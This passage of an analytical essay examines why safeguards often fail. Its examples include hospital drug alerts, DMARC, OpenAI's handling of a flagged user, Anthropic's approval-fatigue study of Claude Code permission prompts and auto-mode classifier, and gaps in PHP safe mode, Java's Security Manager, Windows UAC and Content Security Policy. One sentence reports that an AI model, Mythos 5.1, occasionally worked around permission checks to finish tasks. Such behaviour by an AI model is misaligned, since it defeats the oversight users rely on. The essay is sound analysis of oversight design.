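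An override can be appropriate, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies of several kinds of alert, in which the share of overrides that assessors considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similarly wide range for interaction alerts. The average override rate is therefore a poor guide to how many patients were in danger. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured what happened to patients.

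*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so they apparently saw little to correct in the rest. Almost half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners, and some were false alarms because the software did not use patient data such as heart measurements. But prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so some of the overrides were probably mistakes, which doctors were willing to correct once a colleague pointed them out.

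Much also depends on what the software requires after an alert. Tang, Zhang and colleagues studied a Shanghai hospital whose software flagged 123,914 questionable prescriptions in 2024 and handled them at three levels (*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 2026).

| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
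|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the alert was only a notice | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The notice only flags a problem, and it stopped almost no prescriptions. Still, the difference between the review levels exaggerates the effect of the requirement, because the hospital did not assign prescriptions to them at random and may have reserved compulsory revision for the clearest errors. Doctors also dropped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for dosage or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the recorded condition. The study's statistical model did not adjust for the review level, so it can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of the kind of error.

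Time was a problem in this hospital too. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, an online pharmacist could review it, but the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. About a fifth of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists were issued this way. When the reviewer is too busy to respond, a review step with such a deadline flags a prescription but does not stop it.

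### A policy of doing nothing

Some flags trigger no action because their owners chose this. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain tell other mail systems what to do with email that uses the domain's name but fails an authenticity check. The owner can ask them to reject the email, quarantine it (usually in a spam folder), or take no special action, a policy called "none".

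Suppose a thief forges the accounting firm's address and sends its clients new bank details for paying their bills. If the firm's DMARC policy is "none", the firm isn't asking its clients' mail providers to stop the message, though their spam filters may still catch it. The providers can send the firm summary reports, typically once a day, showing which servers sent mail in its name and how much of it failed the check. A client may have paid the thief before a report arrives, and the firm gets no warning if it never gave an address for the reports.

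"None" is meant as a starting point. A firm often sends legitimate mail, such as invoices or newsletters, through outside services, and strict enforcement would block mail from any service it had forgotten to set up correctly. The reports let the firm find these services first. But moving to enforcement takes work and carries some risk of losing legitimate mail, and the standard doesn't require it. Large mail providers now require bulk senders to have a DMARC policy, but they accept "none".

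### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over worrying interactions with ChatGPT but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the same person shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026).

The flag worked, and OpenAI had the power and about eight months to act, but it judged the danger too low to refer the case to the police. Its standard at the time, quoted in Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". After the ban, the attacker created a second ChatGPT account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Even an effective ban would only have removed access to a chatbot, whereas the police might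 have been able to look into the person's circumstances. It is unknown whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that February, OpenAI wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. It had also made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked when OpenAI had made these changes but got no answer.

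Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister also asked the company to review, for possible referral, every message it had flagged in the past year. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

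A lower threshold for referral also has drawbacks. People write about violence in fiction, in anger and when they are seeking help, and each mistaken referral could bring the police to someone who has done nothing wrong. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who would have benefited from it. Geist favours more transparency from companies over more reporting to the police. Transparency would help outsiders judge whether a company's threshold is reasonable, but someone would still have to decide whether to refer each account.

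### The cost of reading every flag

A chat service that handles 10 million messages a day and flags 0.1% of them produces 10,000 flags a day. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, reviewing them takes 500 hours a day, which is the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends with staff who work five days a week raises the number to about 88, not counting holidays and sick leave. Reassessing a year of flags, as the minister asked OpenAI to do, would take this service another 182,500 hours.

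With only 20 reviewers, the service would have to leave 6,800 flags unread every day or spend less than a minute on each. Even three minutes is a short time to decide whether someone is planning a murder or just writing a thriller about one.

Serious dangers may also be very rare among the flags. If 10 of the day's 10,000 are serious, a reviewer who reads 160 a day will see a serious one about once every six working days. The reviewer should dismiss all the others, and could easily start doing so automatically. The service could have an AI model read the flags first and pass on only the worst, much as in auto mode's two-step check. This would save a lot of labour, but no person would see the cases the model wrongly dismissed.

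### What flags are good for

Flags are easy to add to a working system because they don't change what it does. They also don't have to interrupt anyone, as long as they go to a separate reviewer rather than to the person doing the work, as the hospital alerts do. They are most useful when harm builds up slowly. The Equifax theft went on for 76 days, so an alert that came a week late could still have prevented most of it.

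Records help even when nobody acts in time to stop an attack. The Equifax attackers left the logs on the affected systems intact, and investigators used them to reconstruct the attackers' commands and work out whose data was taken. Without the logs, the company would have had much more trouble deciding whom to warn.

Flags can also provide the evidence an organisation needs before it starts blocking. DMARC reports do this for email, and some of the real cases Anthropic used to test auto mode came from flags raised after the fact.

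Flags are only as reliable as the rule that produces them. Until April 2024, the Shanghai hospital's software flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of a nasal spray. Pharmacists then revised the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. The earlier count reflected the old rule rather than how doctors were prescribing, so the absence of a flag did not mean a prescription was safe.

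The accounting firm could use flags in this way before it turns on its filter. For a month, the program would mark the emails it would have blocked but still send them, and the office manager would check the marked emails and a sample of the rest. If almost every marked email to a new address were legitimate, she would know that blocking them all would mostly interfere with business. If the program marked few harmless emails for containing passwords, the firm could start by blocking emails that contain passwords. The program would not stop a real theft during that month.

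## Human approval in practice

A review step would stop the theft if the office manager refused to send the email. To refuse, she has to understand what the email would disclose and to whom, pay attention to it even if it is the fortieth she has checked that day, and be free to say no.

Reviewers have difficulty understanding a request when the prompt shows a command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents harming people's files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a clear prompt may not be enough, because the information a reviewer needs may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose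 an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and an hour later makes the folder public. Each request could look harmless to someone who had forgotten the other or never seen it.

A reviewer's freedom to refuse approval often depends on their employer. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

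### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

People who have to approve too many actions may stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment that measured how well people review commands. Anthropic used the results to justify letting auto mode's classifier, rather than the user, approve most actions by default.

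A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. They blocked the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier did equally well in long and short sessions.

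Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If the approval rate had stayed at that level, testers would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143. Some of the decline in blocking may also have a cause other than fatigue. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert the command, and the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest from the start.

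With this many testers, chance is a minor concern (a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 12% to 16%). A larger concern is that they may not have behaved as they would at work. They used a test environment and code that wasn't their own, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read much more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

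Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to support a decision about that product. It reported how many dangerous commands each side caught, but not how many harmless ones the classifier blocked, although the classifier's false alarm rate was low in earlier tests. A plainly dangerous command unrelated to the session may also be easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's own overeager actions, 17% of which it missed in those tests. An average over 1,053 people also shows little about the most careful of them. Anthropic had written in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

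Independent evidence also suggests that people often approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%, which is not significantly lower. These developers may check the finished code carefully but pay much less attention to what the agent does while producing it, and some of those actions leave no trace in the code.

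The results are better for each type of action taken separately, with the share of developers who often approved it without close review ranging from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. So most developers say they usually check, while most of Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command. Developers may overestimate how careful they are, or the testers may have had too little reason to be careful.

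People can do considerably better than those testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions but only about 6% of the actions the task required.

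Yan's experiment had only 18 prompts, each describing the action in everyday language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless prompts before the one that mattered, which is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent. Yan's result also doesn't mean that people made a mistake about the other 40%, since some may have been happy to have the lounge pass.

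### How users empty a review step

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the number alone is weak evidence of that. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous action and no others would approve 99.9%. The tester experiment is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

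Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts, or none. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches off permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or chosen not to be prompted again about shell commands in Claude Code. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing approval for such commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose programming language, which is nearly the same thing. If these are shares of all users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a standing approval wrote a very broad one. The share of users with such approvals was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

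A developer who has approved the same test script thirty times can sensibly allow it permanently, since they learn nothing from another prompt and a rule that covers only this script would do little harm. But an agent writes new scripts all the time, and a narrow rule doesn't match them, so the prompts continue. A rule that covers every script would stop the prompts, but it would also allow a script that deletes the project. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that turns repeated approvals into a permanent rule could therefore permanently allow actions that a person approved only because they were tired.

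Suppose a company requires a person to approve every command, and its agents attempt 1,000 dangerous commands in a year, spread evenly over all sessions. A quarter of them, 250, occur in sessions where the developer has switched the prompts off. If standing approvals cover half of the remaining 750, 375 reach a person. People block about 51 of these at the testers' rate of 13.6%. The review step therefore stops about 5% of the dangerous commands, but an auditor who only checked whether the approval feature existed would find nothing wrong.

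The figure of one half is an assumption, and real sessions differ. Agents probably do more in sessions without prompts, since nobody interrupts them, in which case even fewer dangerous commands would reach review. Developers may switch prompts off mainly on projects where little can go wrong, though Wu and colleagues found little sign that people loosen their checks only where it is safe. The 65 developers in their survey who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check less closely when the agents did ask, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

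Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking. The reports show that some of these users lost something they cared about, but not how often this happens, because they leave out all the sessions where nothing went wrong.

### Laws that require a person

Governments worried about automated decisions have often required a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Many call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that the person can override the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too much.

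Green makes two objections to human oversight policies. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and training helps only to a limited extent. Second, the policies can create a false sense of security when governments rely on them anyway. A human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

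Yan's experiment offers some support for the last point. One group approved every action, another had a model decide which actions to ask them about, and a third wrote its own standing rules. All three reported a high sense of control, with no reliable differences between them, but the group that wrote rules blocked far fewer of the unwanted actions.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, instead of relying on individual overseers. The public would then review and approve the algorithm's use. Whoever adds the review step would have to prove that it works, with evidence such as an experiment like Anthropic's run by someone with no stake in the result.

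Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and lending. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, however, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

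These duties match the conditions for a working review step fairly closely, but the law can't guarantee that an overseer has enough time or a tolerant manager. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company that sells recruitment software can put a warning on the screen, but the employer who buys it decides how much time a recruiter has for each candidate. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements will not apply until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

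Knowing about a bias may do little to correct it. The European Commission's research service tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had recommendations from an AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, a second had recommendations from an AI that ignored both, and a third had no AI. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned the first group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

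Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without an AI tended to prefer women, while those with the discriminatory AI tended to prefer men. Yet participants often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Its bias still affected their choices, so a reviewer who often rejects recommendations can still fail to correct the fault the review is meant to catch.

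A field experiment in child protection had a better result. Staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with or without an algorithm's advice. *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff with the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff alone, and smaller disparities than the algorithm would have produced alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone is a calculation, since no agency let it decide unaided. The result is still evidence that human oversight can be more than a formality. However, these staff were making their own decisions with a tool's advice, whereas someone who approves an agent's commands is checking a stream of decisions the agent has already made.

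### Fewer and larger decisions

Defenders of human review can reply that permission prompts are an unfair test, because nobody reads hundreds of cryptic commands carefully, but people might do well with a few important decisions in plain language. Anthropic's usage data seem to support this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

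The gap is less impressive than it looks, because a plan contains many actions. Suppose users object to 3% of individual actions and reject a plan if they object to any of its steps. If the objections are independent, the chance that they reject a plan with 16 steps is

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

Users could reject 39% of plans even if they examined each step no more carefully than they examine a prompt. This figure assumes that plans are all the same length and that objections are independent, which isn't true in practice. Even so, the rejection rates for plans and prompts can't show on their own that people review plans better.

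People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many plans were therefore probably rejected because they were poor ways to do the task.

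The 39% rejection rate shows that approving plans has not become a reflex, since people who reject that many must be reading at least some of them. It doesn't show how often people approve dangerous ones. Researchers could measure that by repeating the tester experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Plan approval also comes too early to catch some problems. The agent may not yet have opened the web page that contains a prompt injection, and unless something else restricts it, it keeps the same authority after approval and can depart from the plan.

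Yan's experiment tests whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In the second group, the model allowed eight harmless actions and requested approval for the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. In the third group, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided what to ask about | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions blocked |
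|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the assistant asked about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant, through standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People with fewer prompts did not refuse more of the unwanted actions. The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully random. Because 18 prompts is already few, the experiment can't show what happens when a developer goes from 200 prompts a day to five.

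There is better evidence for making decisions easy to understand. Among Yan's participants who reviewed every action, only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The user had asked for neither, but the risk of telling strangers that a home is empty is easy to see. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely, but a diff also gives a reviewer something specific to check.

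Some companies already reserve human review for a few kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes two examples. An engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both are satisfied Anthropic customers, and neither has measured how many mistakes these reviews catch.

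The Garner Health rule is at least easy to apply, because software can usually tell that an action sends a message without judging whether the message is harmful. For the accounting firm, a similar rule could hold for approval only emails that send an attachment to a new address. If there were three a day, the office manager would have time to phone the client to check that the request was genuine. But she would never see a tax return that the assistant pasted into the body of an email, or one that it sent to the wrong existing client.

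## Incomplete coverage in software security retrofits

If the assistant pastes a tax return into the body of an email, the rule doesn't hold the message and the office manager never sees it. Reviewing the held emails more carefully won't help, because the assistant can still send the same information this way. Designers of several well-known software safeguards ran into the same problem when they added checks to systems already in use.

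How much an open route matters depends on what might use it. Suppose a layer covers 90% of the routes to some harm and stops 95% of the dangerous cases on those routes. An accident, such as a program deleting the wrong file because of a bug, doesn't look for a gap. If accidents fall evenly across the routes, the layer stops

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of them. Of the 14.5% that remain, 10 percentage points come through open routes and 4.5 are misses on covered ones.

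An attacker who knows about an open route will simply use it, and the layer does nothing to stop him. An attacker who doesn't know has to search. Suppose there are ten routes, one of them open, and he tries them in random order, once each. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of his first k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − k/10) × 0.95^k

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
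|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 100% |

An attacker who does not know where a layer's gap is has no better chance of hitting it on a single attempt than an accident does. A layer with a gap can therefore still protect a system if the owner notices failed attempts and locks the attacker out. But software attackers can often search for the gap beforehand on their own copy of the system, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

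Closing the last route would raise the share of accidents stopped from 85.5% to 95%. For the attacker who knew about the gap, it would cut the chance of success on a single attempt from 100% to 5%. Complete mediation, which requires every action to pass through the check, therefore matters most to people who expect attacks.

AI agents don't fit neatly into either group. An agent with no harmful goal may still try another way to finish its task when a check stops it, as Mythos 5.1 occasionally did by working around permission checks. A gap that accidents would rarely hit could matter much more with such an agent.

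### PHP safe mode

PHP is a programming language for websites. In the early 2000s, hosting companies commonly put many customers' sites on one server, and the web server program ran all their PHP scripts under its own account. One customer's script could therefore read any file the web server could, including a file with another customer's database password.

PHP's developers added a setting called safe mode, which let a script open a file only if the script and the file had the same owner. The rule applied only to PHP, and many hosting companies also let customers run programs in other languages, which had no equivalent check. In 2005, a reader commented on the PHP Manual's *Safe Mode* page that vandals whom the setting kept out would "simply use Perl", another common language.

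Coverage was incomplete within PHP too. Every function that accessed a file had to perform the ownership check, and the developers kept finding functions that didn't. Many optional extensions never performed it.

Safe mode also caused problems for honest customers. If a script saved part of a page to a file to load it faster next time, the file belonged to the web server rather than the customer, so safe mode could stop the script from reading it. Some customers worked around the restriction in ways that exposed their files to others on the server.

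The PHP Manual called it "architecturally incorrect" to solve the problem inside PHP, but said many hosting companies used safe mode for the time being because the alternatives in the web server and operating system weren't very realistic. PHP's developers deprecated the setting in version 5.3.0 and removed it in 5.4.0, released in 2012.

Safe mode probably prevented some accidents, such as a badly written script overwriting a neighbour's files, but a customer who wanted to read those files could still do so with a program in another language. Hosting companies could prevent this by running each customer's programs under a separate operating system account, because the operating system checks file access whatever language a program is written in.

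### The Java Security Manager

Java's Security Manager had much better coverage in theory. It dates from the first version of Java, when browsers downloaded small programs called applets and ran them on the user's computer. Java's built-in code called the Security Manager before opening a file or a network connection, and the Security Manager blocked applets and allowed programs already installed on the machine.

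In Java 1.2, the designers retrofitted these checks to installed programs. All code now started without permissions, and users granted each program the ones it needed. This directly applied the principle of least privilege to limit the damage from a flaw in an otherwise trustworthy program.

In *JEP 486*, the proposal to permanently disable Java's Security Manager, Mullan and Buckley count more than 1,000 methods (callable pieces of Java's built-in code) that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges temporarily. Even getting the local time could require raised privileges, because Java had to read a time-zone file that the program itself might not have permission to read.

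In practice, most Java programs got no protection from these checks. The Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line, and few people turned it on. Mullan and Buckley write that, in their experience, most applications that did enable it "blindly grant all permissions to their code".

It was hard to adopt only part of the Java Security Manager. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which proposed deprecating it, gives the example of a developer who only wants to restrict which files a program can read. Because the Security Manager refused anything not on the list of permissions, the developer also had to list everything else the program needed to do, such as writing files. *JEP 411* notes that the easiest solution was often to grant every permission. A drawback of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended is that a frustrated developer may abandon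 the restriction instead of correcting the list.

Even a carefully configured Java Security Manager could miss attacks that misused a program's own permissions. It checked whether the program had permission for an operation, and in these attacks the program often did. For example, an attacker could send a web application data that made it misuse its permission to read files or query a database. According to OpenJDK, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software issues on an industry list from 2020. Some permissions also let a program combine several safe operations to do something that should have required a stronger permission.

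The Java team deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 in 2021. On November 12, 2024, Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* announced that Java 24 would permanently disable it. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says a later release will remove what remains of its programming interface.

Both proposals come from people who wanted to stop maintaining the feature, and who based their claims about how few people used it on experience rather than a survey. A few projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch, did use it to restrict their own programs. But Mullan and Buckley report that the warnings in Java 17 caused hardly any discussion, which would be surprising if many companies had relied on it. They recommend restricting the whole program from outside with containers or the operating system's controls, an approach that does not depend on a thousand Java methods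 each performing a check.

### Windows User Account Control

For years, people commonly used Windows with full administrator rights, and many developers wrote programs that depended on this, often unintentionally. A program with those rights can change almost anything on the computer, including the antivirus software. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, starts an administrator's programs with ordinary rights and asks for approval when one needs more.

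Microsoft originally wanted User Account Control (UAC) to be a barrier against malicious software. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich explains that the company dropped this goal because of usability and compatibility. Ordinary programs and those approved to run with administrator rights still shared many files and settings, because existing software relied on this. Malicious software with ordinary rights could therefore tamper with something an approved program would later use, and gain administrator rights without requesting them through the UAC prompt.

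Many people complained about the number of prompts in Vista, so in Windows 7 Microsoft allowed many of the system's own components to gain administrator rights without asking the user. Russinovich, who worked at Microsoft, accepted that other software could take advantage of this. He argued that doing so would "require deliberate intent" and that a legitimate developer would rather fix the program. He conceded that malicious software could do it too, but said it could already get past the prompts in Vista.

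This makes sense if UAC is mainly a defence against accidents and bad habits. Russinovich says its primary purpose was to let more people work with ordinary rights, and that it was already changing how developers wrote software. It also broke malicious programs written to rely on administrator rights. But malicious software with ordinary rights could still steal or delete all of a user's own documents without triggering a prompt.

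Attackers had many years to find gaps in User Account Control (UAC). Google's security research team Project Zero wrote in January 2026 that malware regularly used known UAC bypasses and that a public collection listed 81 techniques. Microsoft had closed some of them, but others still worked silently on the latest version of Windows 11. Microsoft's policy is not to fix UAC bypasses through security updates by default, though it may fix them in a later version of Windows.

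Microsoft then built a successor called Administrator Protection. It gives each administrator a hidden second account, which Windows uses only for approved tasks. The two accounts no longer share a user profile, and Windows' own components are no longer exempt from the prompt. In its documentation, Microsoft called this "a new security boundary" and promised to fix any reported security bugs.

Before releasing UAC's successor, Microsoft asked a Project Zero researcher to look for problems in it, and he found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Google Project Zero (2026) traces five of them to one long-standing weakness in how UAC handles accessibility software, which sometimes needs to control other programs' windows. The successor reused much of UAC's code and kept some of its unfixed bypasses. Another bypass relied on behaviour the researcher had known about for years,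 but which became useful to attackers only because of how the new feature worked.

Microsoft fixed all nine, but compatibility problems arose again. Microsoft switched the feature off in December 2025 because of a problem with an application, and its documentation advises against using it on computers that need certain virtual machine features. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), the notes for a Windows update, announced that the feature was starting to roll out again, turned off by default, and that it is "not classified as a formal security boundary".

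They don't explain the change in wording or say whether the promise to fix every reported bug still holds. That promise may matter as much as the design, because a safeguard that attackers study for years will keep its coverage only if someone fixes the bypasses they find. Administrators still have the older UAC until their organisation turns on Administrator Protection, and Microsoft makes no general promise to fix UAC.

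### Content Security Policy

A browser lets the scripts on a web page do whatever the user can do there. On a webmail site, for example, a script can read the user's messages and send new ones. In cross-site scripting, an attacker uses a flaw in the site to insert their own script, which has the same access.

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends with its pages. Among other things, it can specify which scripts the browser may run. If a flaw in the site lets an attacker insert a script, a good policy can stop the browser from running it.

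Many sites write scripts directly into their pages, and a strict Content Security Policy blocks these inline scripts. To keep older pages working, the standard includes a setting, "unsafe-inline", that allows them. An attacker can also insert inline scripts, so this setting can remove the policy's main protection. Other policies trust every script from certain domains, such as one that a large company uses to serve scripts to thousands of sites. If anything on a trusted domain lets an attacker run commands of his choice, he can get past the policy without breaking its rules.

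*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) measured how common these gaps were. A Google search index of about 100 billion pages contained 26,011 different Content Security Policy (CSP) configurations on about 1.68 million hosts (roughly, individual websites). An attacker could bypass 94.72% of these policies, and 90.63% had a setting, such as allowing inline scripts, that removed all protection against cross-site scripting. At least half of the stricter policies had other gaps, and 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often trusted for scripts contained something an attacker could exploit.

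The result was even worse by host: 99.34% of the hosts that had a policy got no benefit from it against cross-site scripting. This is higher than the share of policies, presumably because many sites used the same weak policy. A policy is a second line of defence that only makes a difference once a site has a flaw that lets an attacker's script in, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of the sites were open to attack.

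An attacker also doesn't need to search blindly for the gap, because the site sends its policy to every visitor. He can read the policy and, as Weichselbaum and colleagues point out, use automated tools to find a trusted domain he can exploit. He is much closer to the attacker who knows the open route than to the one who tries ten routes at random.

Far more sites now have a Content Security Policy, but the evidence that these policies are good is weaker. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found a policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites (about 21%) that answered its survey on June 13, 2026, up from about 1,400 in the same survey in 2016. The "unsafe-inline" setting appears in 46.8% of the policies. Report URI sells a service that helps sites improve their policies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to weak ones, but it publishes the raw data.

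Web Almanac's *Security* (2025 edition) found a policy on a similar share of sites, 21.9%, but reports "unsafe-inline" in 92% of script rules. This is higher than Report URI's 46.8% mostly because Report URI counts all policies, while the Almanac counts only those that restrict scripts. Most sites with a policy in the Almanac's survey use it for other purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections or preventing other sites from displaying their pages inside a frame. Such policies don't need "unsafe-inline" because they don't restrict scripts, so its absence from the other half of Report URI's policies doesn't mean those policies stop cross-site scripting.

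The 92% figure may overstate the problem, because browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" in some policies, including those with a nonce, a random one-time code that the site attaches to its own scripts. Some sites include both so that older browsers still work. About 20% of the script rules use a nonce, so at least 12% contain both. Neither survey repeated the 2016 tests for bypasses, so it is hard to say how much the overall protection has improved.

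Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended nonces, which are one-time codes that a page's approved scripts must carry. An attacker who inserts a script doesn't know the code for that page, so the browser doesn't run the script, whether it is inline or comes from a domain the site would otherwise trust. The site no longer has to keep a list of safe domains, which the researchers judged infeasible for a complex application.

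Google adopted this approach on its own sites. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, cross-site scripting's share of Google's payments to people who reported flaws fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. The approach may not explain the whole drop, because Google introduced other protections over the same period, and a share of payments can also fall when a company pays more for other kinds of flaw. The drop still suggests that a determined company can make a policy work on large, old websites. In Report URI's 2026 survey, 24.7% of policies used a nonce.

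### A portal without a second factor

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims and payments for a large part of the US health system. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the attackers used stolen credentials to log in to a remote access portal on February 12. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. UnitedHealth's policy required it on all systems reachable from the internet.

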